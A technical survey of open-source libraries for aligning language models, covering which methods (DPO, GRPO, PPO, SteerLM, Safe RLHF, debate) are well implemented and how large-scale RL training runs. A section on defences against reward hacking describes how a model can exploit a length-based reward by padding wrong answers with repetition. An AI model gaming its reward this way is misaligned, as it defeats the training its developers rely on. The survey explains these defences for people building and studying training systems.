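That division is also the strongest argument that defaults matter, because tuning could not have removed it. The five PPO codebases that Liu and colleagues examined didn't offer the divisor as a setting, so a search over learning rates and KL coefficients would have left it in place, and might even have hidden the error by finding the values that worked best with the biased loss. Finding the error required comparing the code with the equation.

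The evidence also comes almost entirely from researchers, who have reasons to tune settings and who publish what they used. Someone who fine-tunes a model for a small company with a copied configuration file usually publishes neither the file nor the results. Defaults probably affect such models more than research papers suggest.

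## Which alignment methods got solid implementations, and which did not?

A library's default settings matter only for the methods it includes. Researchers have proposed many ways to make language models safer or easier to oversee, but only some come with code that other people can install and rely on. Official support ranges from trainers that people use every day to example scripts that the maintainers might soon delete.

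A solid implementation meets five conditions that an outsider can check:

1. Its developers promise not to break the interface without warning.
2. It has automated tests.
3. Someone has trained a model with it and matched a known result.
4. It runs on large models.
5. Its developers still maintain it.

Matching a known result is the hardest condition to meet and the best evidence that an implementation is solid. Automated tests are weaker evidence, since even TRL's experimental methods have them.

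GRPO and its variants come closest to meeting all five, but only if TRL and verl are counted together. TRL gives GRPO a stable interface. verl's developers published the code behind DAPO, a GRPO variant, and report that it scored 50 points on AIME 2024 with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. verl also runs on the largest open models, but in March 2026 Hugging Face rated its interface only partly stable.

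### What the libraries covered in the summer of 2026

The table draws on overviews by the developers of TRL, OpenRLHF, verl and NeMo-Aligner. "Not listed" means the overview doesn't mention the method, although code for it may exist. The entry for distillation in verl comes from Hugging Face's comparison.

| Method | TRL 1.11 (August 2026) | OpenRLHF (September 2026) | verl 0.9.1 (August 2026) | NeMo-Aligner (2024, archived in 2025) |
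|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Stable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reward model | Stable | Yes | Can use one, lists no trainer | Yes |
| DPO | Stable | Yes | Only in a separate package | Yes |
| KTO | Stable | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| PPO | Experimental | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| RLOO | Stable | Yes | Yes | Not listed |
| GRPO | Stable | Yes | Yes | Not listed |
| DAPO | Settings of the GRPO trainer, with one part missing | Yes | Yes, with the code for its published result | Not listed |
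| Distillation | Stable | Not listed | Yes | Not listed |
| Process reward model | Experimental | Not listed | A related method, PRIME | Not listed |
| SteerLM | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Yes |

NeMo RL, which replaced NeMo-Aligner, covers SFT, DPO, GRPO and PPO.

Since version 1.0, TRL has added KTO and the newer distillation trainer to its stable list. Hugging Face still marked KTO as experimental in early June 2026. PPO was still experimental in August, although Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* for version 0.8.1 shows that it was once in the main package. OpenRLHF treats PPO as a core method and uses it as the default reinforcement-learning algorithm.

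Hugging Face's March 2026 entry for verl lists no preference training, which is still nearly right. The self-play recipe has been in a separate repository since January 2026. In August 2026, verl's developers released a version of VeRL-Omni, a package built on verl for models that handle images and other media, with DPO for one Qwen model. Ordinary DPO for text models is still easier to find in other libraries.

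OpenRLHF has moved in the opposite direction from TRL. Its overview once listed scripts for KTO, iterative DPO, rejection sampling and process reward models. By May 2026 its table of supervised and preference methods had shrunk to SFT, reward models, and DPO and its variants IPO and cDPO. The reinforcement-learning table has grown, and had seven entries in September.

### Copied settings and reproduced results

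Many entries in TRL's Paper Index give a configuration for reproducing "the paper's setting". In August 2026 most of these configurations were short lists of values copied from the papers. They help users get started, but they don't show that anyone reproduced the paper's result with them.

The index lists a learning rate of $10^{-2}$ for IPO, a variant of DPO with a different loss. That is 10,000 times the $10^{-6}$ listed for DPO. The value is copied correctly from the IPO paper, which tested the loss on small artificial problems where such a rate is reasonable. On a language model, it would almost certainly wreck the weights, and anyone who used the configuration in a real run could wrongly conclude that IPO doesn't work.

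Other papers leave out values that a programmer needs. The DeepSeekMath paper doesn't specify GRPO's settings, so Hugging Face uses those from DeepSeek's R1 paper, including 16 answers per question and a maximum length of 32,768 tokens. XPO, which adds an exploration bonus to DPO, has two coefficients without published values, and the index uses TRL's defaults for both. In such cases, a user who follows the index is partly testing Hugging Face's choices.

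A few methods have better evidence. TRL's PPO trainer has a published reference run with the 1B summarization models, although the trainer remains experimental. Shen and colleagues used PPO in NeMo-Aligner to train Llama 3 70B and reported a score of 8.13 on MT-Bench, with GPT-4 Turbo as the grader, compared with 7.96 for the SFT model they started from. The gain is small on a ten-point scale, but it comes from a complete run on a large model, and NVIDIA released both the reward model and the finished model for others to examine.

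### Why new loss functions get in easily

Most of the methods in TRL change the loss but not the data format. In August 2026, the Paper Index listed 20 papers under the DPO trainer. One is DPO itself. Users select the methods from fifteen others through the `loss_type` setting, sometimes combined with settings such as loss weights, and the remaining four through other options. All of these methods can train on preference pairs, so the code that loads data, applies the chat template and distributes work across GPUs stays the same.

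Robust DPO illustrates how small such an addition can be. It addresses a real problem in alignment, which is that human raters sometimes mark the wrong answer as better. Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that a label is reversed, and let $\mathcal{L}(a, b)$ be the DPO loss when answer $a$ is marked as better than answer $b$. The new loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(y_c, y_r) - \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(y_r, y_c)}{1 - 2\varepsilon}$$

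Suppose $y_c$ is the better response. With probability $1-\varepsilon$ the label is right and the formula applies as written. With probability $\varepsilon$ the label is reversed and the two losses swap places. When we average over both cases, the $\mathcal{L}(y_r, y_c)$ terms cancel and the remaining terms add up to $\mathcal{L}(y_c, y_r)$, because $(1-\varepsilon)^2 - \varepsilon^2 = 1 - 2\varepsilon$. So on average, the model trains as if every label were correct.

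In a made-up example, a pair has a DPO loss of 0.13 when labeled correctly and 2.13 when the label is reversed, and one label in ten is wrong. Ordinary DPO has an average loss of 0.33 over ten such labels. Robust DPO gives −0.12 for each correct label and 2.38 for the reversed one, which averages 0.13. The code needs only the two losses, which come from the margin that DPO already computes, and an estimate of $\varepsilon$, which is the hard part and is left to the user.

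Adding a loss takes so little work that TRL includes DiscoPOP, which a language model helped discover by searching over possible formulas. It has its own `loss_type` value, like the other losses.

When a paper combines a loss with something else, the library tends to implement only part of it. The table shows what the August index lists for five such papers.

| Method | What TRL provides | What the user has to supply |
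|---|---|---|
| RSO (statistical rejection sampling) | A hinge loss for preference pairs | The code that selects strong pairs |
| Iterative reasoning preference optimization | DPO combined with the SFT loss | New answers from the current model and another round of training, repeated |
| APO and CLAIR | The APO losses | The contrastive preference pairs that CLAIR contributes |
| DAPO | The loss, the clipping and the handling of overlong answers | Dynamic sampling |
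| Reward-model ensembles | A term that centres the reward model's scores | The ensemble |

Hugging Face's example for RSO contains a placeholder function, with a comment saying that users should replace it with real selection logic. Hugging Face also warns that TRL doesn't automate the loop in iterative preference optimization. Libraries also differ in how much of a method they implement. DAPO's dynamic sampling aims to keep questions on which the model got some answers right and some wrong, since GRPO gets no training signal from a group with equal rewards. OpenRLHF has an option for this filtering.

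Users can also easily customize training through the reward function. In OpenRLHF and TRL, they can write a Python function that receives the model's answers and returns a number for each. In OpenRLHF's example, the function returns random zeros and ones, with a comment that users should replace them. Users still have to find a reward that measures the right thing.

### Process reward models

Unlike an ordinary reward model, which scores only the finished answer, a process reward model scores each step of the reasoning, so a model can't get full marks by reaching the right answer through a mistake. This appeals to people who work on oversight because a person can check the steps even when the final answer is hard to judge.

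Hugging Face links its trainer for these models to a 2022 paper on school mathematics problems. In that paper, the share of wrong final answers fell from 16.8% to 12.7%, and the share of solutions with faulty reasoning, among those with a correct final answer, fell from 14.0% to 3.4%. Training on final answers alone reduced wrong answers about as much and needed less labelling, but reducing reasoning errors required feedback on the steps.

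The paper gives no training settings, so the index lists only two TRL-specific options, which set the separator between steps and whether to train on every step. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* for version 1.7.0 includes an example script, but the trainer was still experimental in August 2026. Under the five conditions, the trainer is maintained and has an example, but it lacks a stable interface, and the index contains no matched result. OpenRLHF's overview no longer lists its own implementation.

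verl supports a different form of process reward through PRIME, which learns to reward individual steps from whether the final answer was right. This avoids the expense of having people label each step, but it also weakens the case for process rewards as an oversight tool, because no person has checked the reasoning.

### SteerLM and NeMo-Aligner's menu

Shen and colleagues described five training methods in NeMo-Aligner: SFT, PPO, DPO, SteerLM and self-play fine-tuning (SPIN). SteerLM is the most unusual, because it aims at the same result as RLHF without any reinforcement learning. It works in three steps:

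1. NVIDIA's developers train a model to grade answers from 0 to 4 on qualities such as helpfulness, correctness and toxicity.
2. That model adds grades to a large collection of existing prompts and answers.
3. The language model trains with SFT on the prompts, the grades and the answers, so that it learns what an answer with given grades looks like.

At inference, the software adds the best grades to the prompt, for example `helpfulness:4,correctness:4,toxicity:0`, and the model writes an answer to match. A user could in principle change these values without retraining the model, which neither PPO nor DPO allows.

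SteerLM's grades also let people see which qualities the model has learned to favor, whereas a reward model combines them into one score. But the grading model needs training data in which raters have scored each quality separately. NVIDIA seems to have reused the grading step for PPO, since it named the reward model from its PPO run Llama3-70B-SteerLM-RM.

The rest of the method is less well supported. NVIDIA has archived NeMo-Aligner, so the SteerLM code there gets no more fixes. OpenRLHF's overview once listed conditional SFT, a related technique, but no longer does. A user could still run SteerLM's last step with any SFT trainer, since the grades are just text in the prompt, but the grading model and the annotated data need a maintainer.

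### AI feedback and written policies

Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, replaces many human judgements with a written list of principles. A model writes an answer, criticises it using one of the principles, and rewrites it. Developers then train on the rewritten answers with SFT. After that, a model compares pairs of answers against the principles, and developers use its choices to train a reward model for reinforcement learning.

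TRL's Paper Index had no entry for Constitutional AI in August 2026, but TRL has trainers for each of the method's training steps: SFT for the rewritten answers, reward modelling for the comparisons, and GRPO or PPO for the final stage. It doesn't include the principles or a tool that writes the critiques and comparisons. A team could run the whole method with TRL and a few hundred lines of its own code.

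TRL's online DPO trainer supports AI feedback without a constitution. During training, the model writes new answers and another model picks the better one, so the preference pairs always come from the current model. The paper that proposed the method reported better results than both DPO and PPO in its own experiments. The trainer was still experimental in August, as were TRL's trainers for two related methods, Nash-MD and XPO.

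TRL's index listed neither OpenAI's deliberative alignment nor Anthropic's character training. Deliberative alignment, published in December 2024, teaches a reasoning model the text of a safety policy. A model given the policy writes examples of reasoning about it, a judge model filters them, and the target model trains on those that remain. Reinforcement learning follows, with a judge that is also given the policy. Character training uses a similar approach for personality. Developers write down traits, and the model produces answers and ranks them by how well they fit those traits.

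The reinforcement-learning half of deliberative alignment would fit the libraries' existing interfaces. OpenRLHF's developers suggest judge models as one use of their reward function, and a judge's prompt can include a policy. Generating and filtering the training examples for the supervised half takes more work, and the quality of the result depends heavily on the policy's wording, which a company may not want to publish.

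TRL's experimental trainer for self-distilled fine-tuning (SDFT) gives the teacher extra information that the student doesn't see, from a dataset column called `privileged_context`, and trains the student to match the teacher's predictions. Hugging Face's example puts a worked answer in that column. Judging from how the trainer works, a safety policy or a list of traits could go there too, and the student would then learn to behave as if it had read the text, though it might do so only in situations that resemble the training prompts.

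R1's entry in the index describes four stages, the last of which trains the model to be helpful and harmless in all kinds of conversation. Hugging Face offers its GRPO trainer for replicating "the reasoning-heavy stages", and the example rewards are for accuracy and format. The trainer can work with other rewards, but a user who follows the example will reproduce R1's training in problem solving and leave out its training in harmlessness.

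### Safe RLHF and competing rewards

A single reward model has to trade helpfulness against harmlessness in a way that nobody can inspect. Safe RLHF, proposed by researchers at Peking University in 2023, separates the two. Raters judge the qualities independently, and the team trains a reward model $r$ for helpfulness and a cost model $c$ for harm. Training then solves

$$\max_\theta\; \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\;\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \lambda\,\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[c(x, y)\big] - d\Big)$$

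Here $d$ is the highest average harm that the developers will accept, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty on harm. During training, $\lambda$ rises while the average harm is above $d$, which increases the penalty for harmful answers, and falls once the average harm is below $d$. The algorithm thus finds the trade-off that fits the developers' limit.

Safe RLHF is hard to implement. Ordinary PPO uses four models, and Safe RLHF brings the total to six by adding the cost model and a second value model that predicts future costs. The code also has to update $\lambda$ during training. Safe RLHF doesn't appear in TRL's index or in the overviews of OpenRLHF and verl. Researchers often release code with their papers, so a method can work without being in a general library, but its users then depend on the original team.

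Some of Safe RLHF's data may have been adopted more widely than its algorithm. OpenRLHF's example command for training a reward model uses a dataset whose name ends in `safe_pku`, which suggests that the dataset mixes in safety comparisons from the Peking University group. If so, the example combines helpfulness and harmlessness into one score, which Safe RLHF was designed to avoid.

TRL has a simpler way to combine rewards, called GDPO. Plain GRPO adds the rewards together and then normalizes the total within each group of answers. GDPO normalizes every reward by itself first, so that one with little variation isn't drowned out. Suppose a group has four answers with rewards of 1 or 0 for being helpful and for being harmless:

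| Answer | Helpful | Harmless | Sum of raw rewards | Sum after normalizing each reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.42 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.42 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.58 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.73 |

Answer D is harmless but unhelpful, perhaps a refusal, while A and B are helpful but harmful. Adding the two rewards gives all three answers the same total. If each reward is normalized separately first, training discourages D more strongly than A or B, because answers like D are rare in this group. A user can change the reward weights, but fixed weights can't guarantee a limit on harm. Safe RLHF sets such a limit directly, although the limit's accuracy depends on the cost model.

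### Debate

In debate, two models argue for different answers and a judge, usually a weaker model or a person, decides which made the better case. Its supporters hope the judge can supervise models that know more than the judge does. TRL's index had no debate method in August 2026, and neither OpenRLHF's overview nor verl's mentions one.

Open-source libraries have some of the components needed to train models by debate. OpenRLHF can train on multi-turn exchanges in which a user-written environment replies to the model after each turn. That environment could contain an opposing model and return the judge's verdict as the reward. This would train one debater against a fixed opponent, whereas debate normally trains both sides together. MARTI, a modified version of OpenRLHF from May 2025, is for training systems of several interacting models. The verl developers list Dr. MAS, a project with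 the same purpose.

Debate is probably held back more by a lack of suitable tasks than by software. It needs tasks where the judge can't simply look up the answer but researchers can still measure whether the verdict was right. Without them, a library has no known result to match, and matching one is the most important condition for a solid implementation.

### Defences against reward hacking

In reward hacking, a model scores well without doing what its developers wanted. The oldest defence is the KL penalty, which every major library implements for at least some methods. Most newer defences in the libraries add terms to a loss or reward.

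One of TRL's reward functions gives short correct answers a higher reward than long ones and penalizes long wrong answers less than short ones, to keep the model exploring. A model can exploit this by padding wrong answers with repeated text. TRL therefore includes a second function that penalizes repeated phrases, down to −1 for purely repetitive text, and Hugging Face recommends using the two together. OpenRLHF can also reduce the reward for answers that reach the length limit. These functions are easy to use but prevent only known exploits.

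Other defences change the training algorithm. Regularized preference optimization adds a small amount of the SFT loss to DPO to keep the model from learning to give answers that score well without being good. In verl, PF-PPO filters out examples whose rewards may be unreliable. Both papers report gains, but neither method can detect a reward that is consistently wrong.

The ensemble entry in the earlier table comes from *Helping or Herding?* (2023), whose subtitle states that ensembles of reward models reduce reward hacking without eliminating it. An ensemble trains several reward models and combines their scores, so that an answer has to please all of them. TRL uses only another idea from the paper, a term in the reward-model loss:

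$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r_\psi(x, y_c) - r_\psi(x, y_r)\big) + \eta\,\big(r_\psi(x, y_c) + r_\psi(x, y_r)\big)^2$$

The added term removes the arbitrary constant in reward scores. Scores of 5 and 3 fit a preference pair as well as scores of 1 and −1, but with $\eta$ at 0.01 the first two scores incur an extra loss of 0.64 and the second two incur none. This makes scores easier to compare across models, which an ensemble needs, but by itself it does nothing to prevent reward hacking. TRL includes the term as a setting in its reward trainer but does not implement the ensembles described in the paper.

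Hugging Face also wants TRL to detect trouble during training. In March 2026 it described automatic warnings that it hoped would catch problems such as a model "over-optimizing the verifier". Its three sample warnings covered unused GPU memory, rewards with almost no variation and overly large updates. None of them measures whether the answers are getting worse, which was the problem in the failed 1B summarization runs.

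### Where the loss-function explanation fails

The explanation that new losses get in easily predicts most of what the libraries contain, but there are several exceptions.

Some complex methods got into the libraries. PPO needs four models and a generation loop, yet every library in the coverage table has had it at some point. InstructGPT used PPO, so many people wanted it enough to build it. On-policy distillation needs a teacher model, sometimes on a separate server, and its newer trainer became stable within months. SPIN repeats a loop in which the model writes its own answers to the prompts in an SFT dataset, and DPO then trains it to prefer the human-written ones. Each new round uses the updated model as the reference. Shen and colleagues could package the whole loop because it reuses the DPO loss and needs no new human data.

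A simple loss makes a method easy to add to a library, but Hugging Face also considers how many people use it. In its TRL library, ORPO, CPO and SimPO were still experimental in August 2026, although all three are losses on preference pairs. OpenRLHF's overview dropped KTO, even though KTO trains on a fixed dataset of answers, as DPO does.

SteerLM and the first half of Constitutional AI don't need their own trainers. Their contribution is in the data, and both end in ordinary SFT, which the libraries already support. They are therefore more available than their absence from a list of trainers suggests.

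Human raters are not always an obstacle either. For Llama 2, Meta's raters recorded how much better the preferred answer was on a four-point scale. TRL handles this with one extra dataset column, a margin $m$ that the reward model has to exceed:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r_\psi(x, y_c) - r_\psi(x, y_r) - m\big)$$

If the chosen answer scores one point higher than the rejected one, the loss is 0.31 when the raters saw almost no difference ($m = 0$) and 0.69 when they called it significantly better ($m = 1$), so training pushes harder to widen the gap in the second case. TRL can use the raters' judgments because they are stored as numbers in a table. Meta also trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, but the TRL entry doesn't cover how Meta combined them.

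A method enters a library easily when its new part can be expressed as a loss, a reward function or a dataset column. Safety methods are often harder to add because their new part is a written policy, a second model that has to interact with the first, or a process for collecting judgements. Strong demand can overcome this, as it did for PPO. Demand for reasoning models brought GRPO into every library, but there has been no comparable demand for a safety method.

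### What safety researchers do with the libraries

In much published safety work, researchers take a standard algorithm from one of these libraries, change one part and study what happens to the model. Glass and colleagues, for example, modified verl's PPO to test whether further training undoes activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by altering its internal activations. Others need a standard RLHF baseline to compare with their own method, as in *SuperHF*.

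Safety research benefits from solid implementations of ordinary methods even when the libraries have no safety method. A researcher who finds that PPO weakens some safeguard needs to know that the effect comes from PPO and not from a masking error. TRL's separate trainer for each method also helps, because a researcher can copy one file and edit it, though the copy misses later bug fixes unless the researcher merges them in.

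verl's developers list more than 70 projects built with the library on its package page, and none of the one-line descriptions mentions safety or harmlessness. Most of the projects are about mathematics, coding, search, agents or images. Project teams ask to be added to the list, so it undercounts people who modify the library for a single paper. But it does suggest that most of the users who file bug reports and request features want models that solve harder problems.

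## How do the libraries run reinforcement learning on large models?

PPO and GRPO need the model to write new answers at every step, which takes most of the time on a large model. Much of the engineering in verl, OpenRLHF, NeMo RL and now TRL goes into keeping GPUs busy while the model writes.

### Why generation dominates

During training, a GPU can process all the tokens of a finished answer in one pass because they are already known. During generation, each token depends on the ones before it, so the inference engine has to run the model once per token. In each of these small passes, the GPU spends more time fetching weights and stored results from memory than calculating. Engines such as vLLM reduce this inefficiency by generating many answers at once.

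Generating longer answers takes more time. Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing* (2026), a March survey of 16 open-source reinforcement-learning libraries, gives the example of a GRPO step with 64 prompts and 8 answers to each, or 512 rollouts. If every answer has 32,000 tokens, the model must generate about 16 million tokens. A 32-billion-parameter model on one NVIDIA H100 GPU generates about 1,200 tokens a second across all the answers it is writing at once, so generation takes about 3.7 hours before any training begins.

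| Length of each answer | Tokens for 512 answers | 7B model, one H100 | 32B model, one H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | 1 million | 3 minutes | 14 minutes |
| 8,000 tokens | 4 million | 11 minutes | 56 minutes |
| 32,000 tokens | 16 million | 45 minutes | 3.7 hours |

Eight GPUs would cut the longest time to about 28 minutes if the work divided perfectly. It usually divides unevenly, because answers to one question can range from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens. GRPO can't compute an advantage until it has the rewards for the whole group, so one long answer holds up the other seven. Agents that call tools make the wait less predictable, since a rollout may last seconds or hours.

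Generation was already the bottleneck when answers were short. In 2024, Hu and colleagues profiled PPO on Llama 2 7B and found that generation took 80% of the time. Using vLLM for generation in OpenRLHF lowered that share to 56% for the 7B model and 50% for the 70B model. The share has since risen again because reasoning models write much longer answers.

### Sharing GPUs or separating them

A library can alternate generation and training on the same GPUs. In this colocated design, the GPUs generate a batch of answers, free the memory that generation used, train on the batch, and start again. The new weights are already on the right machines, though the library may need to rearrange them.

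In a separated design, some GPUs only generate and others only train. The library has to send the new weights over a network from the training GPUs to the generating GPUs, but neither group has to switch jobs. Separation alone saves no time if the groups still wait for each other. In March 2026, TRL's GRPOTrainer could already use a vLLM server on separate GPUs, but training stopped until every answer was finished, and both groups stopped while the weights moved.

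Under ideal conditions, running generation and training on separate GPUs is slightly slower than having all the GPUs share both jobs. Suppose one step needs 224 GPU-minutes of generation and 56 of training. Sixteen GPUs that share both jobs and divide the work perfectly finish in 17.5 minutes. If 13 generate while 3 train, the step takes about 19 minutes, because the 3 training GPUs need 18.7 minutes to do their part. Separation is faster in practice when long answers leave shared GPUs idle, when the work divides badly across many GPUs, or when switching between the two jobs is slow.

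### HybridFlow's controllers

A large model adds another difficulty because the library must split it differently for training and generation. Training involves a lot of calculation and benefits from splitting the model into many pieces, or shards, one on each GPU. Generation is limited by memory speed and often runs faster with fewer shards and more copies of the model. In the HybridFlow paper, which describes the design of verl, Sheng and colleagues give the example of a 7B model on eight GPUs. Training might use eight shards, while generation might use four copies of the model with two shards each.

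Most earlier RLHF libraries ran a separate program on every GPU. This is efficient because each program can issue its own calculations without waiting for instructions. But the programs running the policy must send its finished answers, and the programs running the reward model must contain matching instructions to receive them. Adding a model or changing the order of steps therefore requires editing the code of every model involved.

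The alternative is one central program that directs everything. It is easy to read and change, but on a large model it would have to send out billions of small operations, and the GPUs would wait for it. HybridFlow uses a central program only to coordinate between models, through a short list of commands such as generating answers, computing rewards and updating the policy. Within each model, every GPU still runs its own program.

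When the policy finishes generating, the controller receives references to the answers, not the answers themselves, and passes them to the next model. Each of that model's GPUs then fetches only the portion it needs, directly from the GPU that holds it. Every operation has a rule for distributing its inputs and collecting its outputs, so the value model's code doesn't depend on how the policy was split across GPUs.

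Sheng and colleagues write PPO in eight lines this way. Safe RLHF, with its additional cost model, takes five more. ReMax, which replaces the value model with one extra generated answer, needs one more generation call but fewer lines elsewhere. verl's design thus removed much of the difficulty of adding Safe RLHF to a library in 2024, so the method's absence from verl's list of algorithms in 2026 must have another cause, probably low demand.

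### Resharding without a second copy

HybridFlow keeps the policy on the same GPUs for training and generation and rearranges its weights between the two. For example, training might split a model into quarters across GPUs 1 to 4, with a second copy on GPUs 5 to 8, while generation splits it into halves. The usual numbering would give GPU 1 the first half, GPU 2 the second, GPU 3 the first again, and so on. GPU 2 holds the second quarter for training, which is in the first half, so it would have to store both that quarter and the second half.

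HybridFlow gives the first half to GPUs 1 and 2 and the second half to GPUs 3 and 4. GPUs 1 and 2 already hold the first two quarters between them, so each only has to fetch the other's. Every GPU receives a quarter of the model and reuses the quarter it has. Microsoft's DeepSpeed-Chat gathered the whole model on every GPU before splitting it again, which in this case means fetching seven eighths of it. One iteration then runs as follows:

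1. Small groups of GPUs exchange shards until each GPU holds its part for generation.
2. Each copy of the model receives its share of the prompts and writes the answers.
3. The GPUs exchange the answers, so that those training on the same data have the same batch.
4. The library returns the weights to their training layout.
5. The policy trains on the batch, and the next iteration starts with the updated weights.

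Sheng and colleagues report that this cut the time for switching between training and generation by 55% on average, and by up to 89% for 70B models, where it saved 78 seconds compared with the slowest alternative. They also found that, on 16 GPUs, a 7B model generated answers in 60% less time when split in two than when split in eight, as it was for training.

### The speed-up figures

The paper's headline result is that HybridFlow processed between 1.53 and 20.57 times as many tokens a second as other libraries. The range covers three algorithms, models from 7B to 70B, and clusters of up to 128 NVIDIA A100 GPUs. For PPO, the comparisons were:

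| Library and version | HybridFlow's average gain | Largest gain | Main cost in the other library |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeed-Chat 0.14.0 | 3.67 times | 7.84 times | Gathers all the weights at every switch |
| OpenRLHF 0.2.5 | 3.25 times | 5.93 times | Keeps two copies of the policy and sends weights between them |
| NeMo-Aligner 0.2.0 | 12.52 times | 20.57 times | Recalculates earlier tokens while generating |

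The 20.57x speedup over NeMo-Aligner mostly reflects a missing feature. The version tested had no KV cache, which inference engines normally use to store intermediate results for tokens they have already processed, and generation took up to 81% of its time. The 1.53x speedup comes from running ReMax with a 7B model on 128 GPUs, where OpenRLHF was the strongest baseline.

verl's own developers made these measurements in 2024, and they measured speed but not the quality of the trained models. Sheng and colleagues forced every answer to be exactly 1,024 tokens long because some of the other libraries couldn't refill a batch when an answer ended early. That was fair to those libraries, but it removed the problem of long answers holding up short ones. The results are therefore a poor guide to the libraries' speed on reasoning models in 2026.

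The paper's tests of model placement have aged better. Putting all four models on the same machines was fastest on 16 to 64 GPUs. On 96 or 128 GPUs, spreading them out was usually faster, because dividing a fixed batch among too many GPUs leaves each with too little work. With one 13B model on 128 GPUs, the best arrangement gave 64 GPUs to the policy, 32 to the value model, and 16 each to the reward and reference models. Four models can be grouped on machines in 15 ways, and HybridFlow includes a program that searches these options before a run.

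### Letting both jobs run at once

The libraries in Hugging Face's survey mostly take another route to busy GPUs. They separate generation from training and put a buffer between them, so that the two can overlap:

1. The generating GPUs write answers continuously. A reward function scores each one and adds it to the buffer.
2. The training GPUs take a batch from the buffer whenever they are ready and update the weights.
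3. After one or more updates, the library sends the new weights to the generating GPUs.
4. The generating GPUs carry on, and by then the buffer contains answers from more than one version of the model.

The buffer's size controls how far generation and training can get out of step. In verl's "one-step-off" mode, which AMD describes in its guide to the library, the GPUs generate the next batch while training on the current one. verl's fully asynchronous mode streams answers one at a time, and the user sets their maximum age. verl's *Recipe* for that mode, written by a contributing team in October 2025, reports training Qwen2.5-7B 2.35 to 2.67 times faster on 128 GPUs with no significant effect on the results.

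Eight of the 16 libraries, including verl, NeMo RL, Open Instruct and OAT, coordinate all this with Ray, a system for starting and supervising programs across many machines. Ray can restart a crashed inference engine in the middle of a run and give generation more GPUs than training. But it is a large dependency and makes errors harder to trace. PRIME-RL, PipelineRL and Ant Group's AReaL rely mostly on ordinary Python tools.

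Hugging Face presents the separated design as the one that every library reached independently. That agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because Hugging Face set out to survey libraries built around asynchronous training. The survey leaves out OpenRLHF, which also uses Ray, and one author explained in the comments that the list was only a first pass.

TRL added asynchronous training late. Its GRPOTrainer generates answers, scores them and updates the model in turn. In a March 2026 survey done to prepare for a second trainer, Hugging Face called this approach simple and dependable but acknowledged that it leaves performance unused at scale. By version 1.3.0, TRL's *Asynchronous GRPO* documented AsyncGRPOTrainer, in which a background worker collects answers from a vLLM server and scores them while a training loop reads them from a queue. The documentation for version 1.12.0 still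 lists the trainer as experimental and includes an example that uses it to train a complete coding agent.

The trainer limits how many answers it requests at a time. By default, the limit is the number of answers each update uses multiplied by the largest number of updates an answer may lag behind. If each update uses 16 answers and an answer may lag by at most 4 updates, the trainer requests at most 64 answers at a time, because any more would be too old by the time training reached them.

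Users can also tell from the queue whether generation or training is slowing a run down. In the documentation for the distillation trainer that shares this design, Hugging Face advises users to look at two waiting times together. If training keeps waiting because the queue is empty, the run needs more GPUs for generation. If generation keeps waiting because the queue is full, training is the bottleneck, and the answers in the queue are getting older.

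### Sending the new weights

In bf16, the 16-bit number format most libraries use, a 7B model takes up 14 GB and a trillion-parameter model takes up about two terabytes. In a separated design, an update of that size may have to cross the network after every training step. Most libraries broadcast the weights with NCCL, NVIDIA's software for moving data between GPUs.

Besides copying the weights, each library needs a map between the trainer's arrangement of them and the inference engine's. Prime Intellect explains that the two may differ because vLLM converts a model from its published file format into one that suits its own calculations. For models beyond a trillion parameters, *Large-Scale Sharded Weight Transfer with Ray Direct Transport (RDT) in vLLM* (Hao, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) describes a transfer engine that handles the weights in shards to limit memory use and time.

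However, about 99% of the weights' bf16 values stay the same from one step to the next, according to measurements cited in Hugging Face's *Shipping a Trillion Parameters With a Hub Bucket* (2026). The bf16 format keeps only about two to three significant decimal digits. By the rule of thumb in the same source, a typical weight of 0.019 has to move by roughly 0.00007 before its bf16 value changes. At a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-6}$, an update moves it by about 0.000003, some 25 times too little. The trainer stores the weights at higher precision, so these small updates add up until the bf16 value changes.

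TRL can therefore send only the values that changed, with their positions. For a 0.6B model, this reduced each transfer from 1.2 GB to between 20 and 35 MB. In one logged example, the whole transfer took 9.4 seconds, but the inference engine paused for only 1.1 seconds. Hugging Face first tried to use the optimizer's records to predict which weights would change, but this found only about 30% of them, so TRL compares every weight before and after the step.

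verl can do the same, and verl's *Delta Weight Sync* reports times for whole transfers:

| Model | Machines for training and generation | Full broadcast | Changed weights only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 and 1 | 9.1 seconds | 3.8 seconds |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2 and 2 | 23.2 seconds | 12.5 seconds |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 4 and 4 | 36.9 seconds | 12.0 seconds |

Although only 1% to 3% of the data changed, the transfers were just two to three times as fast. Finding the changed weights, collecting them from the training GPUs and putting them in place evidently takes most of the remaining time. The survey's figure of about 20 milliseconds for verl's full broadcast calls for caution, because verl's own measurement in the table is more than 400 times as long, even for its smallest model. The survey's figure probably covers a much narrower part of the process.

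When new weights arrive, the generating GPUs are usually in the middle of many answers. The libraries handle this in different ways:

| What happens to unfinished answers | Examples in March 2026 | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The engine swaps the weights between two tokens and continues | PipelineRL; an option in Open Instruct | One answer comes from several versions of the model |
| The engine stops the answers, then resumes from what it had written | SkyRL, SLIME | It has to process the earlier text again |
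| The library sends no new requests and lets running answers finish | AReaL; the default in Open Instruct | GPUs empty out while the longest answer finishes |
| The library changes weights only between batches | OAT, TorchForge | Every GPU waits for the slowest answer |

### Stale rollouts

Staleness is the number of times the model has been updated since it wrote an answer. If the current model would rarely write that answer, training on it is partly wasted on behaviour that has already changed.

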